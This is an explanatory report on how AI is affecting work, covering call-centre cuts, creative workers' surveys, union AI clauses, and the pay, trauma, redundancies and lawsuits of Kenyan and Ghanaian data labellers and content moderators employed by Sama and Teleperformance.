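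Other employers have been more direct. The Bloomberg article on call centres reported that Microsoft's customer service workforce, including contractors, had fallen from about 50,000 to 40,000 in recent years, and that Uber had cut 10% of its customer service jobs in an effort to embrace AI. The hotel company Hyatt fired 30% of its in-house support staff for the Americas in 2025. Salespeople at several technology companies told Bloomberg that they routinely pitch call-centre AI as a way to cut labour costs, which is good evidence about motive because it contradicts what the industry usually says in public.

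AI can also help call-centre agents do their jobs. *Call center employees in the Philippines aren't worried about AI* (Lim, 2025) describes software that listens to a call and finds information so the agent can resolve the problem faster. A survey by the Philippine outsourcing industry's trade group found that 56% of companies were bringing in AI and about 8% had cut staff. But the survey dates from 2024, and Bloomberg's later report forecasts the steepest job losses in countries like the Philippines, which do much of the work that is easiest to automate. Call-centre workers were right that the tools of early 2025 weren't ready, but that is no longer much reason for confidence.

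### Creative work

Since redundancy figures leave out freelancers' lost commissions, the main evidence on creative work is what people report about themselves.

In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed its members, and about 800 replied. Of the illustrators, 26% said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 37% said it had reduced the value of their income. Among translators, the figures were 36% and 43%. A University of Cambridge survey of 258 published novelists in 2025 found that 39% thought AI had already reduced their income, and about half expected it to eventually replace their work entirely.

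These percentages measure how many people were affected, not how much money they lost, so a translator who lost one job in a year counts as much as one who lost all of them. Only a small minority of the Society's members answered, and those who had been harmed had more reason to respond. Like the workers in IPPR's survey, they also had to guess why they lost work, since a publisher that stops calling may be using AI, have found someone cheaper or be publishing fewer books. Respondents can also miss work lost to AI, because an illustrator never hears about a commission that a client gave to an image generator from the start.

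The surveys show that a substantial number of working professionals blamed AI for losses when official employment figures showed very little effect. The gap between translators and illustrators makes sense, because translators had faced usable machine translation for years. The novelists' expectation of complete replacement is a forecast, and novelists have no special knowledge of how AI will develop, though they know their own market.

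The Guardian's June 2026 commentary, as To Vima recounts it, drew on an interview study of creative workers by Alexandrea Ravenelle, a sociologist at the University of North Carolina. A musician was composing simple loops and rhythms to train AI music systems, which was the best-paid work she could find. A writer had a short contract rating AI-generated text. An actor who said he was broke took a job that he understood would reduce the need for extras in film and television.

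None of them had been dismissed and replaced. They still had paid work that used their skills, but it was temporary and helped build systems that may compete with them. An employment survey would count all of them as working. Others in the study felt safe because they thought their work was too complex for AI or depended on human judgement. A handful of cases can't show which experience is more typical.

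### What unions asked for and won

Unions have mostly sought a say in how employers use AI, and only occasionally a ban. Britain's Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation to which most large British unions belong, published a draft law in 2024. It would require employers to consult workers before using AI for high-risk decisions such as hiring and firing, and would entitle people to a human review of decisions that software made about them. The draft was a proposal to Parliament and binds no employer. The Finance Sector Union similarly wants Commonwealth Bank to disclose its AI and offshoring plans, including their timing and effects on staff, and to fund retraining.

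Consent and pay are the main concerns for writers and performers. Under the agreement that ended the Hollywood writers' strike in 2023, AI could not count as a writer, so a studio couldn't use an AI draft to reduce a writer's credit or fee. Studios could not require writers to use AI, and had to tell them if any material they received was AI-generated. Writers could choose to use AI if the studio agreed. The agreement did not settle whether studios could train AI on old scripts, but the union reserved its right to object.

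Actors also worry that a studio that scans their face and body may be able to reuse the scans without hiring them again. In December 2025 Equity, the British performers' union, asked members in film and television whether they would refuse scanning to secure protections against AI. Of those who voted, 99% said yes, on a turnout of 75%. The ballot was indicative, meaning it measured support but did not authorise industrial action.

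News organisations have gone further in adding rules on AI to collective agreements, the contracts that set terms for all the workers a union represents at an employer. According to the Reuters Institute, some agreements bar employers from using AI to displace staff, and the PEN Guild, which represents journalists at the American news site Politico, secured higher severance pay for layoffs related to AI.

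Politico's contract also requires notice and bargaining before AI significantly changes people's duties. The company launched two AI products without doing either. One generated written coverage of the Democratic National Convention, and the other produced reports automatically. In December 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract. The union was therefore able to enforce the clause, but only after the products were in use.

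The main dispute of 2026 in American newsrooms was at ProPublica, a non-profit investigative news organisation. About 150 journalists and business staff had been negotiating their first contract since December 2023, and on 8 April they went on strike for 24 hours. They wanted layoffs based on seniority, protection against dismissal without good reason, and the right to refuse an AI tool if they believed in good faith that it would introduce errors, slow their work or break the organisation's ethical rules.

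According to Poynter (2026), ProPublica, which has never had layoffs, answered that it was too soon to know how AI would affect its work and that it would not "make promises we can't responsibly keep". ProPublica had published its principles on AI and said that the union had offered no meaningful edits. The union objected that it could comment on the policy but not bargain over it, and filed a complaint with the federal labour board.

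The employer's argument for flexibility has some merit. A contract lasts for years while AI tools change within months, so a rule that names today's software could block something useful to everyone, including the staff. But that uncertainty is also why workers want a guarantee. If ProPublica really doesn't expect to replace anyone, promising not to would barely restrict it. A right to be consulted on each new tool is probably harder to grant, because it could slow every experiment.

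### Why such clauses are hard to enforce

Rules on AI-related layoffs usually depend on the employer's reason, which the employer is best placed to know and describe. A company that owes extra severance when AI causes a layoff has an incentive to call the next round "structural and operational", the words Commonwealth Bank used in September 2026. Many employers now credit AI for their efficiency, but they may do so less often if it costs them money.

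Such rules also miss the usual way companies shrink, which is by not replacing people who leave. Klarna says it got smaller this way, and Salesforce describes much the same policy in customer support. A ban on AI-related layoffs would not have stopped either. Rules that set staffing levels are easier to check. The Hollywood writers' agreement set a minimum number of writers for many television series, separately from its AI clauses, and a studio that falls short breaks the rule whatever its motive. But employers strongly resist such rules, and a minimum can preserve work that nobody needs.

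Tony Winton of the News Media Guild, whose members include the Guardian's American journalists, told the Reuters Institute that the hardest questions concern uses of AI that don't change the number of staff. At three American newspapers owned by McClatchy, unions filed grievances over a tool that turns reporters' stories into summaries and video scripts. The journalists complained that the company put their names on the results without their consent. This is a serious grievance even if nobody loses a job, and a clause about layoffs would not address it.

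Many of the people most at risk have no such agreement. Hollywood screenwriters move from project to project but have a union that bargains with the studios. British book translators and illustrators generally negotiate alone, and Klarna's on-demand agents may too. A director of the national journalists' union in the Philippines told the Reuters Institute that the union can issue statements and recommendations but leaves bargaining to the few unions at individual employers, and his own newsroom doesn't have one.

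## The people who label data and moderate content

The musician and the writer in Ravenelle's study were earning money by helping to train AI systems. In Nairobi, thousands of people do this kind of work as their main job, many of them for outsourcing firms. The best known of these firms, Sama, is based in San Francisco and has more than 3,000 workers in Kenya, according to Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates employers. A client such as Meta or OpenAI pays Sama an agreed rate, and Sama recruits the staff, sets their wages and supervises them. The workers have no contract with the company whose product they improve, and most disputes about their treatment arise from this arrangement.

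Data labellers tag text, images or video so that an AI system can learn from them. A labeller might outline every pedestrian in street footage so that a self-driving car learns to recognise people. Content moderators review posts or text to find and remove what breaks a platform's rules. A moderator's decision affects a post straight away, whereas a label has an effect only once a developer trains a model on it. Much labelling is just tedious, but some is disturbing. Rojas, in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, interviewed a Kenyan labeller who had spent whole days marking up photographs of crime scenes.

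### ChatGPT's safety filter

OpenAI's work with Sama combined labelling and moderation. GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, had learned from hundreds of billions of words from the internet and sometimes produced violent, sexist or racist text. There was too much training text to clean by hand, so OpenAI wanted a second AI system to detect harmful text, and it needed examples that people had read and labelled to train that system. OpenAI then built the detector into ChatGPT to catch harmful answers before they reached the user. Sama's workers in Nairobi read the kind of material moderators read, but they did so to produce training data, which is why some accounts call them labellers and others moderators.

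Time magazine revealed the arrangement in January 2023 in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), which drew on interviews with four of the workers and hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips. OpenAI had signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000, and paid it $12.50 an hour for the work. Around three dozen people sorted passages describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Sama disputed much of what the workers said.

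| | Workers, and documents seen by Time | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay after tax | About $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists at any time |
| Reason the work ended early | Managers cited Time's story about Sama's Facebook moderators | OpenAI's instructions for a separate project included illegal images |

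A worker has nearly eight minutes per passage at 70 passages a shift, but only about two minutes at 250, and passages could run to more than 1,000 words. Sama declined to say which jobs paid close to $3.74, so the payslips are a better guide to what ordinary labellers took home. Sama said the $12.50 rate also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors, so the gap between that rate and the workers' wages wasn't all profit.

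Sama stopped the work in February 2022 and delivered the last labels in March, eight months before the contracts were due to end. OpenAI called the request for illegal images a miscommunication and said it had never wanted them. That request and Time's Facebook story, published on 14 February, may both have contributed to the early end. Three days after the story appeared, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down its work for OpenAI. Most of the labellers moved to other projects, without the $70 monthly bonus they had received for reading explicit material, and the rest lost their jobs. One labeller recalled telling managers that the work was "a way to provide for our families".

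### The 2023 petition

In July 2023 four of the former workers asked Kenya's parliament to investigate Sama. Niamh Rowe covered their petition in the Guardian on 2 August. According to Futurism, the workers told the Guardian that nobody had properly warned them about the material, and that they got no help with its lasting psychological effects when the contract ended. Two of them described damage to their marriages. The four wanted the government to regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work and to recognise exposure to such material as an occupational hazard.

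Futurism gives the labellers' pay as $1.46 to $3.74 an hour and presents this as part of the workers' complaint. Sama had given Time the same range in January, but the payslips pointed to lower wages, so someone who read only Futurism's story would think the labellers earned more than they probably did. Futurism also refers to an eight-month contract, but by Time's account the labelling lasted about five months and stopped eight months early.

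Sama denied wrongdoing and said that it had paid a living wage, provided wellness support and offered the workers other projects. According to the petition, the workers received no psychological support throughout the contract. Time's interviewees said that counselling was available but hard to use. Their account is easier to believe, because it explains how Sama could point to a counselling programme while workers felt they had no help.

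OpenAI had told Time that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. After the petition, it acknowledged in ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition* that labelling was "challenging work" and said it set ethical and wellness standards for its labellers. It did not answer the petitioners' specific claims about their illnesses. If OpenAI sets the standards, it presumably has some duty to check that a contractor meets them.

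### Smart glasses and the 2026 redundancies

Sama stopped moderating content in March 2023 but kept labelling data for Meta. Some of that data came from Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses, which can record what the wearer sees. In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, and the Kenyan journalist Naipanoi Lepapa reported that Sama's workers had been viewing intimate and apparently private footage from the glasses. Less than two months later Meta ended the contract, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026).

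On 16 April, Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 workers in Nairobi. In the Guardian's *Kenyan Firm Sacks More Than 1,000 Workers After Losing Meta Contract* (2026), activists said the sackings exposed how precarious technology jobs are in the global south.

Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported that Sama had tried and failed to keep the work. Sama's country head, Annepeace Alwala, treated the loss as normal for the industry, telling TechCabal that "client programmes evolve" (*Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*). The Associated Press (2026) gave Meta's position on how contractors should treat their staff, but no reason for ending the contract.

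Meta may have dropped Sama because Sama's workers had talked to reporters, because of a privacy failure, or because it had less need for the labels. The dates are consistent with all three explanations.

### Meta's moderators in Ghana

After the Nairobi operation closed, Meta still needed people to moderate Facebook and Instagram, and for some time it kept their location secret. In April 2025 the Guardian and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, jointly revealed that the moderators were in Ghana. The Bureau's *Social media moderators’ lives are getting worse* (2025) names their employer as Teleperformance, the call-centre operator whose shares fell after Klarna's chatbot announcement.

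Wilmot and Hall (2025) reported in *Suicide attempts, sackings and a vow of silence* that about 150 moderators worked in an anonymous office building in Accra, Ghana. The moderators described mental illness, a punishing pace and opaque targets that decided whether they earned enough to live on. They also said they were told not to tell even their families what they did. Teleperformance replied that it employs licensed psychologists, tells applicants what they may see, and pays basic salaries of more than double Ghana's minimum wage. The pay claims don't necessarily conflict, since double the minimum may still be very little.

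Lawyers who visited the moderators said the conditions were the worst they had seen in six years of such work. The lawyers were looking into a possible case, so they were not neutral, but they could compare the conditions with those at other sites they had seen.

### Is the work exploitative?

A job can be exploitative even if it is better for someone than unemployment, because an employer may take unfair advantage of their few alternatives. Critics say outsourcing firms exploit workers in this way, citing low pay, psychological harm, lack of real consent, and dependence on a single client. The firms say they offer a living wage, medical cover and counselling in places where formal jobs are scarce.

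Fairwork's assessment of Sama is the most careful independent test of that answer. Fairwork scores employers out of 10 on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, and awards a point only when it has enough evidence. Sama scored 3 in 2025, down from 5 in 2023. The researchers examined documents, met managers and interviewed 32 workers. Sama refused them access to its sites and would not approve a company-wide survey, so they recruited workers through unions, workers' groups and social media, which probably attracted people with grievances.

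Fairwork found that some conditions at Sama had improved, and the lower score doesn't mean that others got worse. In 2023 Fairwork had given the company credit for promises, but two years later it awarded points only for changes that had taken effect, and it could not confirm that Sama had kept seven of its 24 commitments.

Fairwork confirmed that Sama pays on time and above the legal minimum, but withheld the point for a living wage because Sama's calculation of that wage left out the cost of feeding dependants. In August 2025 Sama's lowest salary in Kenya rose by about 2% to 30,805 shillings ($238) a month, still below independent living-wage estimates that include a family.

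Sama has also said that it offered four times the local minimum wage. The minimum for a Nairobi receptionist at the time of the OpenAI project was $1.52 an hour. Four times that is about $6, far more than Sama said anyone on the project earned. Kenya has no single minimum wage, so the company may have been referring to a lower one.

Facebook moderators who sued Meta compare their $2.20 an hour with the $18 to $20 they say their counterparts in Europe and America earn. Living costs explain some of that gap. But clients can insist on higher pay. Anthropic, for example, told Rojas that it requires at least $16 an hour for data labellers.

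The evidence of harm is strongest for moderators. The head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital diagnosed serious conditions, including post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in more than 140 of Sama's former Facebook moderators. *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) reports that 81% of those assessed had severe or extremely severe PTSD, with symptoms lasting at least a year after they left.

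These diagnoses are evidence in a lawsuit, and people who sue are more likely to be ill than those who don't. But Sama laid off about 260 moderators in 2023, and if everyone with a diagnosis was in that group, more than half of it was ill even if all the others were healthy. Sama says it offered unlimited mental health support, but moderators described having 70 seconds to judge each item, later cut to 50, which leaves little time to recover or see a counsellor. This evidence doesn't apply to data labellers who outline pedestrians, whose work may be exhausting and badly paid without being traumatic.

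People can't properly consent to disturbing work unless they know what it involves and can refuse it later. One Facebook moderator told the court that he got no warning in his job interview and saw extreme violence on his first day. A labeller who worked on the smart glasses says Sama gave him sexual material that was not in his job description and, when he protested, required him to sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI said it had understood that Sama's workers could opt out of any task without penalty.

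Because jobs are scarce, closing an operation can hurt the workers the closure was meant to protect, as the OpenAI labellers told their managers. The scarcity also lets employers ignore complaints. Workers told Fairwork that when they asked for higher pay or shorter hours, management answered, "You have a choice; you can quit."

The 1,108 redundancies followed a decision by one client and amounted to roughly a third of the Kenyan workforce that Fairwork had recorded a few months earlier. Sama's contracts shift much of the risk of losing a client onto its workers. It gave them no permanent contracts, even after years of service, tied the length of fixed-term contracts to a client's project, and paid no severance when it chose not to renew one. Between contracts, workers wait "on the bench" without wages.

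AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026) describes the bench from the workers' side. The organisation, which investigates automated decision-making, circulated a confidential survey in Telegram and WhatsApp groups and also approached workers directly. Workers said they were managed by algorithm, with scores for speed, accuracy and idle time that could affect their bonuses, shifts and contract renewals. A moderator from Tigray, in Ethiopia, had to make quick decisions about ambiguous posts on the war there, and said this hurt his bonuses. One woman spent months at a time on the bench. The article doesn't give the number of responses or any percentages, so it can't show how common these experiences are.

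Benching still seriously weakens the firms' defence, because Fairwork heard about it too. A worker whose monthly salary covers the bills does not earn a living wage over the year if three of those months are unpaid.

### Unions and lawsuits

In May 2023 more than 150 moderators who had worked for Meta, OpenAI and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, formed what the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre calls Africa's first content moderators' union. Labellers have a separate group, the Data Labelers Association, which had about 800 members when Rojas reported on it. It wants employment contracts, fair pay, breaks, psychological support and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements, which make it hard for workers to compare conditions or describe them in public. The association's secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, annotated pornography and then worked as the hidden human behind "AI" companions,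 according to 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'*.

Neither group had won a collective agreement at Sama by October 2025. Sama's policy allowed staff to join unions and bargain, but the company recognised no independent body, and workers told Fairwork they feared losing their jobs if they organised. A Kenyan court has since ruled that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from workplace agreements, Omelo and Nyarianya reported in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* in June 2026. The right to benefit from agreements will do little for Sama's staff until an agreement covers them.

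Three groups of claims against Meta and Sama concern working conditions or dismissals:

| Filed | Claimants | Main allegations |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator | Human trafficking, poor mental health support, union-busting |
| March 2023 | About 185 former Facebook moderators | Unfair dismissal; Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them |
| Reported August 2026 | 30 former workers, some of whom labelled smart-glasses footage | Forced labour, invalid non-disclosure agreements, unlawful redundancy |

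Meta argues that Kenyan courts have no authority over it because it is not based in Kenya, and that it never employed the moderators. A judge disagreed in the 2023 case and held that Meta was their "true employer", partly because the moderators worked on Facebook's software. Mediation failed later that year. Toussaint Nothias, of New York University, writes that the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's challenge in September 2024, which allowed both older cases to go to trial. In February 2026 the court postponed a ruling in them, delaying the trial again, according to Capital News' *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry* (2026). The workers' important victories so far have been about whether they can sue Meta in Kenya, not whether their allegations are true.

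Reports of the sums at stake are unreliable. The Associated Press says the moderators want $1.6 billion, but Nothias attributes a claim for 1.6 billion to a separate lawsuit over hate speech on Facebook during Ethiopia's civil war. Muthoni (2026), in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports that the newest claimants want 3.6 billion shillings, or 100 million each, though 100 million each for 30 people would be 3 billion. Odongo attributes the same 3.6 billion claim to almost 190 moderators.

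The Oversight Lab, a human rights group that works on technology in Africa, has called for compensation and wants Kenya to regulate outsourcing firms more tightly and investigate the companies involved. Ngugi (2026) reported these demands in November 2026 in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators Who Say the Job Damaged*. When Fairwork published its assessment, however, a bill before Kenya's parliament could have limited outsourcing firms' liability for labour abuses, and 35 workers had gone to court to challenge it.
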